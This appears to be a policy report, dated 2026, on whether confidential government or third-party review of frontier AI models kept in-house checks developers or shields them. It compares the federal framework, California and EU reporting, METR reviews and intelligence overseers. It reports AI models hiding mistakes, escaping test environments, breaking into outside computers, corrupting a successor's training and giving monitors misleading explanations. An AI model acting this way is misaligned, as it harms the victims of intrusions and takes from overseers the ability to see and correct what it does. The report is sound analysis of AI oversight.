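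On 16 September OpenAI tried to make such disclosures more regular with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, such as models hiding their mistakes from users. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide what to investigate. The oldest case dated from October 2025. OpenAI said the reports covered neither all known cases nor their full range of severity. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months after the fact.

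OpenAI has also described a system that reviews tens of millions of interactions by its internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The blog thezvi praises the company for reporting that it took a misbehaving internal model offline while it built new safeguards. These disclosures are the closest to what a cleared body would examine, and OpenAI chose when to make them and what to include.

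Employees have supplied a rougher picture. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total is a poor guide to the danger, because some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Anthropic, for instance, reports in its system card for Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not finish the task any other way. But the public has seen only a small fraction of what the companies have found.

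Then on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in *AI employees sound alarm* who said the unreleased models at both companies were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their claims. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

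Outsiders still lack ordinary operational details, such as how many engineers use the strongest internal models and how closely anyone checks the work. Charnock and colleagues observe that there is no standard procedure for disclosing such details. Without them, a critic of routine internal deployment would have trouble saying exactly what is wrong with it.

### What the disclosures led to

The Hugging Face breach led to a series of corrections. After it became public, OpenAI reviewed its past training and testing runs and found the Medicare intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The intrusion led to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the company now monitors training models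 in real time during tests, raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't, and notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. He said this had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

Outside scrutiny evidently changed how quickly OpenAI admits to breaches. Its effect on how the agents behave is less clear, since there was another breach to report. The Australian government has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would support mandatory disclosure.

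The disclosures played a smaller part in the American response. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The investigation had been under way for months, according to Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, so it probably began before most of the incident reports. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies in mid-October. The disclosures at least gave it something specific to ask for. The FTC has not said whether it has found a violation, and its remit is harm to consumers, which an internal model that quietly corrupted its successor's training might not cause for years.

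Fifteen states also demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach. In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. After the November article, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. By the start of December, the two lawmakers had still only called for action.

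A reassuring approval might also ease wider public concern about AI. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

### How good would the secret body have to be?

A simple model shows how much this matters. Take a harmful internal deployment and define three quantities:

- p is the chance that outside challenge corrects it when no secret body exists.
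- s is the chance that the secret body corrects it.
- d is the share of outside challenge that the body's approval displaces.

The comparison then takes four steps.

1. Without the body, the harm goes uncorrected with probability 1 − p.
2. With the body, outside challenge is weaker. It corrects the harm with probability p(1 − d) and fails with probability 1 − p(1 − d).
3. The body itself fails with probability 1 − s. If the two chances are independent, both fail with probability (1 − s)(1 − p(1 − d)).
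4. The body helps if that is smaller than 1 − p, which rearranges to

s > pd / (1 − p(1 − d))

The table gives the lowest success rate at which the body breaks even.

| Chance that outsiders correct the harm (p) | 20% of challenge displaced | 50% displaced | 80% displaced | All displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 44% | 50% |

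Whether the oversight body helps depends on how many harmful deployments outsiders would have corrected without it. Suppose the body corrects one harmful deployment in five and displaces 80% of outside challenge. If outsiders alone would have corrected 5% of these deployments, the share corrected rises from 5% to about 21%. If they would have corrected half, it falls from 50% to 28%.

The assumption of independence doesn't matter much. If the panel and the outsiders always caught the same cases, the panel's catch rate would have to exceed p, and if they never caught the same case, it would only have to exceed pd. With p at 50% and d at 80%, those limits are 50% and 40%.

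Nobody has measured p, s or d for AI, but the events of 2026 suggest that p varies greatly with the kind of harm. When an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, there is a victim, usually press coverage, and sometimes a regulator. Perhaps half of such cases get corrected in some way. Because victims also have their own reasons to complain, an approval might displace only 20% of the pressure. The oversight body would then have to correct 17% of these cases to break even. For harm that stays on the company's servers, p may be 5% or less, and even if approval displaced 80% of the pressure, the body would break even by correcting 4%. If nine in ten harmful deployments were of this hidden kind, a body that did equally well on both kinds would break even by correcting about 5% overall.

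The defenders have the stronger case under these guesses, because even a fairly timid panel should manage one correction in twenty. Much of the critics' case therefore depends on what the model leaves out, and above all on whether p stays constant, as the model assumes.

Suppose that without a secret body the chance of outside correction, p, would rise by ten percentage points a year, from 5% in the first year to 45% in the fifth, as legislatures passed disclosure laws and journalists learned what to look for. Suppose also that a secret body would reassure legislators enough to keep p at 5%. If the body corrects 20% of harmful deployments and displaces 80% of outside correction, about 21% are corrected every year. That is higher than the rate without the body in the first two years and lower from the third. If the number of harmful deployments is the same each year, the cumulative number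 of corrections with the body falls behind in the fifth year. By then the body would have a staff and a record of approvals, and would be hard to abolish.

The expected rise in public scrutiny is a guess. Australia's planned law and OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting suggest that scrutiny will increase. The debate that Mills reported in November suggests the opposite, because if developers stop releasing their best models, the system cards and user complaints that come with release will stop too. A secret body might then provide the only scrutiny left.

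The calculation should also include deterrence. If the prospect of review stopped 30% of harmful deployments before they began, the threshold in the table's 44% case would fall to about 21%. Defenders of confidential review can't count that whole reduction, because fear of the press and the FTC also deters developers, and approval would weaken that fear.

The number of overseers matters in a similar way. Two bodies that each independently corrected 26% of harmful deployments would together exceed the 44% threshold. But each would also issue its own approvals, which a developer could quote and a regulator could rely on.

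The model also assumes that the body reduces outside challenge, but a body that published some of its criticism could increase it. In that case d would be negative and the body would help at any value of s.

### How far does the surveillance comparison hold?

The belief that d might be large comes from surveillance, where approval by judges and committees coincided with years of public silence. AI developers differ from spy agencies in several ways that affect whether d would be large for them too.

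The applicant would be a company, which has customers, investors, rivals and foreign governments to satisfy, and none of them has to defer to an American panel. Members of the Australian committee would hardly have dropped their questions about Medicare because reviewers in Washington had approved the tests. Company insiders are also freer to talk than NSA employees, who could go to prison for doing what the Axios sources did. These differences suggest a smaller d than in surveillance, which helps the defenders' case. Their case is also helped because the state can stop a company more easily than a court can stop the state. In June 2026, according to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that suspended access to two of its models worldwide.

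Critics can use the same facts. A developer has more reason than the NSA had to use an approval to deflect challenge, because it could show the approval to customers and shareholders, and Anthropic is now a listed company. Internal AI use faces more outside challenge than NSA surveillance did before Snowden, so there is more to displace. Insiders may also lose their freedom to speak under a panel with security clearances. If the panel's work led the government to classify details of internal models, employees could face prosecution for describing those models to a reporter, which would remove a source of challenge without reassuring anyone.

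FISC judges also apply a standard written in a statute, such as probable cause, while a safety panel would have no comparable standard. The laws that touch on internal use are vague on crucial points. Kwon and Casper note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models that a developer uses "extensively" in-house but do not define the word. Under the European rules, developers decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

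The lack of a settled standard helps the critics' case most. A panel could approve a deployment because the developer's safeguards seemed reasonable to its members at the time, and the public would hear only about the approval. Developers would also heavily influence any standard that emerged, since they know the most. Defenders answer that somebody has to work out a standard from real cases, and that only the developers can currently see those cases. This is a good argument for giving reviewers access, but a weaker one for letting them approve deployments before they have a standard to apply.

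The value of d could also be larger than in surveillance because approval would mean something different. A judge who approves surveillance finds it lawful, and people can still argue that a lawful programme is unwise, as many did about phone records. A panel that approves an internal deployment would be telling people that it is safe enough, which would leave them less to argue over because safety is what they are worried about.

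On the other hand, a finding of safety can be proved wrong in public, whereas the phone-records rulings could be mistaken for years without anything happening to show it. If an approved model broke into a hospital's computers, the panel would look foolish within days, and fear of that should make its members careful. But that fear guards only against failures that become visible. According to Mills's November sources, some advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or produced misleading explanations for their monitors. A panel that relied on those explanations could stay wrong for a long time.

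Finally, the government doing the reviewing may want the technology. The government wanted surveillance too, but the judges who approved it belonged to a separate branch. Most of the officials with the clearances and skills to review AI are in the executive branch. OpenAI has a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and Google, Microsoft and several others have deals of their own, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. The chairman of the FTC, one of the few agencies now pressing the companies, also sits on the White House's AI task force.

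As a customer, the Pentagon has some reason to be strict. It would not want to depend on a model that ignores its instructions or leaks files, and its officials may understand theft and sabotage better than any other reviewers. But Mother Jones also reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic because the company was concerned about uses in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A reviewer with those priorities could scrutinize whether a model obeys much more closely than what people order it to do.

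## What is known about the confidential AI reviews already in place?

Several confidential reviews of AI models are already running, and some let the public learn far more than others. The US government reviews powerful models before release under rules it refuses to publish. California and the European Union collect confidential reports from developers. A few outside groups see companies' protected material and publish their own judgement of it. Only California's reports and some of the outside groups' work deal directly with internal deployment. There seems to be no public case yet of a developer or an official using a secret approval to turn away a particular critic. But most of these arrangements are less than two years old, and the most secret one has produced almost nothing that outsiders could check.

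### How the federal review works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking skills. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a review within 60 days. In outline it works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
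2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The agencies measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark and compare it with a threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can repair their own systems.

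The order requires confidentiality and non-disclosure terms to protect the developer. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public anything.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final version is voluntary, and officials cannot use this part of it to create a mandatory licence or permit, though they can still use other powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that made Anthropic suspend two models. The government had never used that power to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy. When it let Anthropic restore one of the two, Mythos 5, it at first allowed access only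 to partners that agencies had picked. Other developers that saw this would have a good reason to volunteer.

A model that its developer never plans to release falls almost entirely outside this process. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so without such a plan they never start. A developer could still ask whether an in-house model meets the threshold, because the order covers models "under development", but the answer would have no consequences. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability. A model that secretly corrupted its successor's training data might be a mediocre hacker, in which case the NSA would have no reason to label it. The framework may affect internal deployment by limiting employees' access during a review, as Fortune described, but nobody outside can confirm that limit while the text is secret.

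The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many companies' models on federal systems would attract attackers. This slightly weakens the security argument for confidential review, because each new cleared reader gives thieves another way to get the secrets.

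### The government stops publishing

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, was the main federal tester of AI models. It tested models before release and published some of its findings.

On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would hand over new models for CAISI to test. A week later the announcement was gone from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed sources gave the reason in a June Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had told CAISI to take the page down while they finished the order. In the week after Trump signed it, officials including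 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect.

Other reporters later confirmed the halt. It outlasted the 60 days that the order allowed for designing the review, so the claim that it was temporary looks weaker than it did in June. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News on 8 November, describes a centre that has stopped publishing and has no permanent leader. Officials had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money, which it needs.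 Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Officials have given only general reasons for the halt. In June a White House spokeswoman called AI policy "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November the White House responded to specific questions from the Associated Press by saying that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

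CAISI's staff went on testing models during the halt, which changed only who could read the results. Officials cut off the public's information directly and did not need an approval to reassure anyone. In the earlier calculation, this lowers p, the chance that outsiders correct a harm.

CAISI's older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI also had little influence on decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to take it offline, and that the tests barely influenced the outcome. The decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders.

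According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework and planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The official would not describe its contents, and reportedly said that although the framework was unclassified, officials were not "going to broadcast" its contents "to everyone". The White House's other argument for confidentiality, as reported in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, is that tests related to national security could contain classified information.

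Hiding the benchmark is sensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn what American agencies consider dangerous. These risks are a much weaker reason to hide who takes part, what they agree to, and how officials choose the partners.

### Who objects, and to what

Protect Democracy, the non-profit that is suing for the text, wants the government to test frontier models rigorously. But it objects that the executive branch set up the review without legislation and now decides which companies may release products and which customers get them early. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. In its court filing, the group adds that Congress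 cannot supervise rules it has not seen, and that companies left out of the partner scheme cannot find out why.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, told The Register that the government could use the partner scheme as a weapon against any company in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware points out that this had arguably already begun, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company was suing to overturn the label.

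Smaller developers object on commercial grounds. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework, so the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. The article also describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the government to publish it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, worries instead that overzealous testing by any office would slow companies down.

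Most of these people fear a reviewer that is too strong and favours some companies, while the critics of the surveillance court fear one that is too weak. The two problems can occur together, because a company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model is unlikely to complain about how they review it. However, OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI and its powers, and later asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding. So at least one large developer was willing to argue for the more open reviewer, though it may also have expected the civilian office to be easier to deal with than the NSA.

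### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to ask four agencies for the text, the participants, the terms and the legal authority. It sued on 1 September. The group said it wanted only the unclassified rules around the classified benchmark and the threshold.

The White House science office quickly sent 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows page after page of grey redaction blocks. Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, learned little from the pages except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved. In September the two sides also reached an agreement about producing documents, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

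On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release anything more, despite that agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an unsigned article on a small website that summarises the government's letter. The letter included an index, which agencies in FOIA suits use to describe each withheld record without revealing it. It lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

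- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government offers as its record of the legal authority for the scheme
- 28 messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the partners cleared for early access to a covered model

Even this bare list shows that officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules, because the first message to a developer is dated 25 June, five weeks before the final text of the framework. It also shows that the scheme was in regular use over the summer. The government had not volunteered this much, and the information came out only because somebody sued.

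The government is withholding the framework mainly under the FOIA exemption for national security, and its letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage". But that exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August the official had described the framework as unclassified. It may have been classified since, because the rules allow officials to classify a document even after somebody has requested it, if a senior official takes personal responsibility for the decision. Or the official may have been speaking loosely. If neither is the case, the government's use of the exemption would be hard to defend, although American judges usually give agencies a lot of latitude on national security.

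The government also claims an exemption under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. That law mainly protects what companies tell the government about threats, so it doesn't obviously cover rules that officials wrote. The commercial exemption claimed for the 28 messages is more convincing, because officials drew up the partner lists from developers' confidential customer lists. But the agencies could black out the customers' names and release the rest.

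A judge who doubts the government's claims may read the seven pages in private and order the release of any part that is harmless. There was no sign of such a ruling in early November, and the text had apparently still not been published by early December. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was unpublished a month after officials finished it.

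### Confidential reports to California and the European Union

California's SB 53 comes closest to a confidential review of internal deployment. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must assess the risk of catastrophe from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule if they tell the office in writing.

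Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under California's records law. The office must publish an annual report starting in January 2027, but that report will cover "critical safety incidents", in anonymous and combined form. The law does not require any public summary of the internal-use assessments, so the first report might give the number of incidents without revealing what any developer said about its engineers' daily use of unreleased models.

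SB 53 also requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. That would matter if a developer described its internal safeguards differently in public and in its confidential summary. Someone in the Office of Emergency Services would have to compare the two, and the law does not require anyone to do so.

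The office does not approve or refuse anything, so a developer has no approval to show a journalist and can only say that it files its reports. This keeps the risk of legitimation low, but the check is also weak, because developers assess themselves and the law gives the state no power to stop a deployment that looks dangerous.

The European arrangement is more demanding on paper. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signatories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, a detailed report on each of their most powerful models around the time they put it on the market. They also report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two for a major disruption of critical infrastructure. They need to publish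 only summaries, as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything commercially sensitive.

Under the AI Act, most of these duties apply to models that a company sells or offers in Europe, so the AI Office would learn about a purely in-house model mainly by chance. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026. The report on the German wiki shows that the Commission receives incident reports, but the report is undated, so it doesn't show how quickly they arrive.

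Confidential reporting to some governments has led another to seek the same information. Virginia's governor has told the state's AI task force to ask companies for the confidential reports and briefings they give to the European AI Office and New York regulators, according to *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), a digest from the law firm Blank Rome. If the companies agree, more officials will have this information, but they will have to keep it confidential, so the public will learn nothing more.

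### Reviewers who publish their judgement

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, for instance by corrupting research or weakening the safeguards on later models. Anthropic was already using the models internally, so this is a risk of internal deployment. The report concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

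METR reviewed drafts of Anthropic's report over several rounds and saw material that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments. METR then published a review under its own name that agreed with the overall conclusion but questioned parts of the argument and the evidence. A separate team inside Anthropic did the same.

Anthropic benefited from being able to show METR's agreement. But anyone who heard about the agreement could read METR's doubts the same day, and other researchers could argue with either side. People who heard Obama defend the collection of phone records could do neither. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models.

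The arrangement has weaknesses that a statute could fix but goodwill probably can't. Anthropic chose its reviewer and decided what to redact, and METR had to trust much of what the company told it about its own systems. METR's later three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring tools was a stronger test, because it could reveal flaws the company didn't know about. Anthropic promised in its revised safety policy of February 2026 that outside reviewers of some future risk reports will see them with few or no redactions and will comment publicly, but no law requires it to keep that promise.

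Government testers have also found problems that the companies fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other weaknesses to take control of the session. OpenAI said it fixed the two flaws within one business day. Anthropic gave the American and British institutes early versions of the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons. After the testers found a general way around the filters, Anthropic redesigned part of the system.

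These are the clearest cases of confidential access leading to a repair. They concern products for customers, and the accounts come from the companies themselves, so failures and refusals may be missing. They also predate the 2026 policy change. Transformer observes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing worth listing or its findings no longer reach the public, which is a real drawback of the secrecy even if CAISI's testers are as good as ever.

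In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, and by 19 November OpenAI had announced evaluators of its own. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls them "somewhat embedded". Evaluators who sit with the engineers could catch what an occasional reviewer misses, such as approvals that take ten seconds. It is too early to say whether they have found anything. Their value as a public check will depend on whether they can publish a disagreement without the company's permission.

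At the end of September, the White House also got leading developers to agree to set up internal control teams, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to supervise the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and according to ABC News the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

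### Has anyone used a secret review as a shield?

The table sets the arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | Who sees protected material | What the public gets | Does it reach models kept in-house? | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal framework under the June 2026 order | NSA and other agencies | The order, but not the rules or findings | Hardly at all | Partners cleared for early access |
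| CAISI's tests | Commerce Department staff | Some reports until June 2026, none since | Only by agreement with the developer | Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025 |
| SB 53 summaries | A few California officials | Nothing on internal use, though incident totals start in 2027 | Yes | None public |
| EU Code of Practice | European AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | Mostly not | None public |
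| METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR staff | METR's own written verdict | Yes | A revised report, and weaknesses in monitoring |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside the companies | Unclear | Probably | Too early |

No developer appears to have answered a specific critic by pointing to a secret approval, although De Mooy's account of the federal review suggests that one could. The closest case so far came in November, when the White House answered questions about one review by mentioning a task force and a future report. That resembles Obama's list of the people who had approved the collection of phone records, except that here nobody had approved anything.

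The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the danger is small. The federal framework is only a few months old, and the reviews most likely to produce an approval that developers could quote barely cover internal deployment. Critics have also been able to point to incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, and citing an approval would have been a poor response to those. An approval is most useful to a developer when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

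Secrecy has led to a lawsuit, the coalition that Stan describes and questions from Congress. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that Americans must not accept what AI produces on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their plans now include oversight of how companies disclose safety incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Such a law would apply to internal deployment far more directly than the June order does.

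The critics' theory predicts less challenge than this, so the episode is some evidence against it. But people challenged the federal framework because it was conspicuous. The president had announced it, it affected who could sell what, and large companies had read rules that their rivals had not. The confidential summaries in Sacramento and the model reports in Brussels are closer to what a cleared body would receive, and they seem to have caused far less argument. Perhaps people don't mind them because neither office approves anything, or perhaps hardly anyone knows these documents exist.

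The protests have also taken up their organisers' time. Protect Democracy has spent months trying to obtain seven pages of procedure, which it still had not seen after the October refusal. Its lawyers might otherwise have spent that time asking what the reviewers found in the models.

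## Which rules help a secret overseer check rather than shield?

No rule requires the federal reviewers to publish anything, so Protect Democracy has had to sue for seven pages of procedure. Some older secret overseers must publish their reasons, hear an opposing side, or accept reviewers that the people under review did not choose. Publishing criticism seems to do the most to keep overseers challenging the people they review, and the best experimental evidence concerns who picks and pays the reviewer. Outside advocates have changed a few outcomes. A ban on citing a secret review as clearance appears to be untested in intelligence and AI, although banks are subject to a similar rule.

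### Publishing refusals and reasons

In the Netherlands, the intelligence services need a minister's approval to hack a computer or tap a phone. A board called the TIB, made up of two members with long judicial experience and a technical expert, then decides whether the approval was lawful. If the board rules that it was not, the service may not go ahead.

In 2025 the board judged 4,615 requests and refused 206, or 4.5%. The year before, it refused 159 of 4,445, according to Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*. The services revised and resubmitted nearly 70% of the requests refused in 2025, for instance by targeting fewer people, and the board then approved them. The remaining 60, or 1.3% of all requests, were either dropped by the services or refused again. Because the 4.5% includes requests that were later revised and approved, it is closer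 to the American courts' count of drafts than to the Justice Department's count of final filings.

The board also explains its refusals. In more than half, it found that the intrusion was out of proportion to the aim, or that the services had not shown it was proportionate. It attributed about a quarter of the refusals at the civilian service, and 15% at the military one, to avoidable carelessness such as missing information. It blamed this carelessness partly on a decision, mainly by the civilian service, to do less legal checking in-house. Other refusals concerned people who were not suspected of anything but might hold information about a target. Readers can therefore distinguish refusals over paperwork from those that blocked an operation on substantive grounds, which the FISC's figures do not allow.

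The board's published doubts about practices it allows affect legitimation more than its refusals do. Dutch services can intercept large amounts of internet traffic from cables, most of it from people they will never investigate. In its report on 2025, the board (TIB) wrote that the yield still did not seem to justify the volume of data, a worry it had also raised the year before. On 6 May 2026, member of parliament Van Houwelingen (2026) quoted this concern to the interior minister in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* and asked what the minister would do about it. Dutch senate questions (Eerste Kamer, 2026) cited the same report. The board's involvement gave opponents something to quote, but it had not slowed the services, which added access points and staff for cable interception during 2025.

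The report also describes an episode that critics of secret courts would find familiar. One service asked to renew an operation that had already run for years, and filed the request under a temporary law in force only since July 2024. The board saw that it would have to refuse. An appeal might have interrupted the operation, so the board contacted the service and suggested filing under the ordinary law as well. It then approved that version immediately. Defenders and critics could not debate whether this was sensible or coaching if the board had not described what it did.

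Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who works part-time, rules on far fewer requests. He reviews ministerial authorisations for the signals-intelligence agency CSE and the security service CSIS, and a single authorisation can cover a whole category of activity. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) lists 14 authorisations in 2025, of which he approved 13 in full and one in part. Its five-year table shows one outright refusal, in 2023. By approval rate alone, he looks about as lenient as the FISC.

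In 2025 CSIS sought permission for its employees and sources to commit a new class of otherwise illegal acts. The commissioner rejected the class because the minister had not explained how it would respect the law's limits on such acts, or considered its effect on universities, the press and democratic institutions. Because his decisions are published, the public can read his objection even if the details of the acts stay secret.

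He also made 33 remarks about concerns that did not justify a refusal, and his later decisions record how the agencies responded. CSE used to tell its minister that it "may" pick up information about Canadians, and now writes that it "will". In 2024 he let CSIS keep one foreign dataset for one year instead of the five it wanted, because it had not given him information about a compliance problem. Lux Ex Umbra's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2024 annual report* (2025), a blog post on Canadian signals intelligence, welcomes the simultaneous release of that year's redacted CSE decisions and finds that successive commissioners have let the public see more, though very slowly. In *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, the intelligence scholar Wark calls the office "secretive, but no more than necessary", but accepts that the public will never see an authorisation. The commissioner cannot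 see everything either, because the law lets ministers withhold cabinet documents they relied on.

Britain's commissioners handle a much greater volume. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts more than 300,000 authorisations and 393 inspections in a year. IPCO's announcement, *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*, takes the small number of refusals as a sign of careful preparation by the authorities and rigour by the judges. It might be, but lenient judges could produce the same number, as with the FISC. The commissioners also encourage agencies to brief them early on unusual applications. According to IPCO, the commissioners or their experts can then give a non-binding view before the formal filing. This probably keeps refusals down, as the preliminary signal does in Washington.

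British publication is also slow. The prime minister decides, after consulting the commissioner's office, whether a report can appear in full. The report covering 2023 came out in May 2025, and IPCO (2025) apologized for the delay. The commissioner submitted the next one on 24 July 2025, and the government laid it before parliament on 16 December.

Still, the reports contain criticism that ministers would probably not have volunteered. The latest reveals that GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, cannot immediately locate thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and other storage devices, some of which may hold intercepted data, according to Cybernews' *The UK’s spy agency struggles to locate thousands of USB sticks*. The commissioner had raised the problem in the previous report, so publicity evidently did not bring a quick fix. TechRadar's *GCHQ has apparently lost thousands of storage devices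 in recent years* quotes his disappointment at how long GCHQ took to investigate. GCHQ now says it has addressed all his recommendations.

Ministers can still use such an overseer to vouch for them. In November 2026 the security minister praised the commissioners' work as essential while defending the powers they supervise (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*). But people could check his praise against public information about the missing USB sticks.

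### Hearing an opposing side

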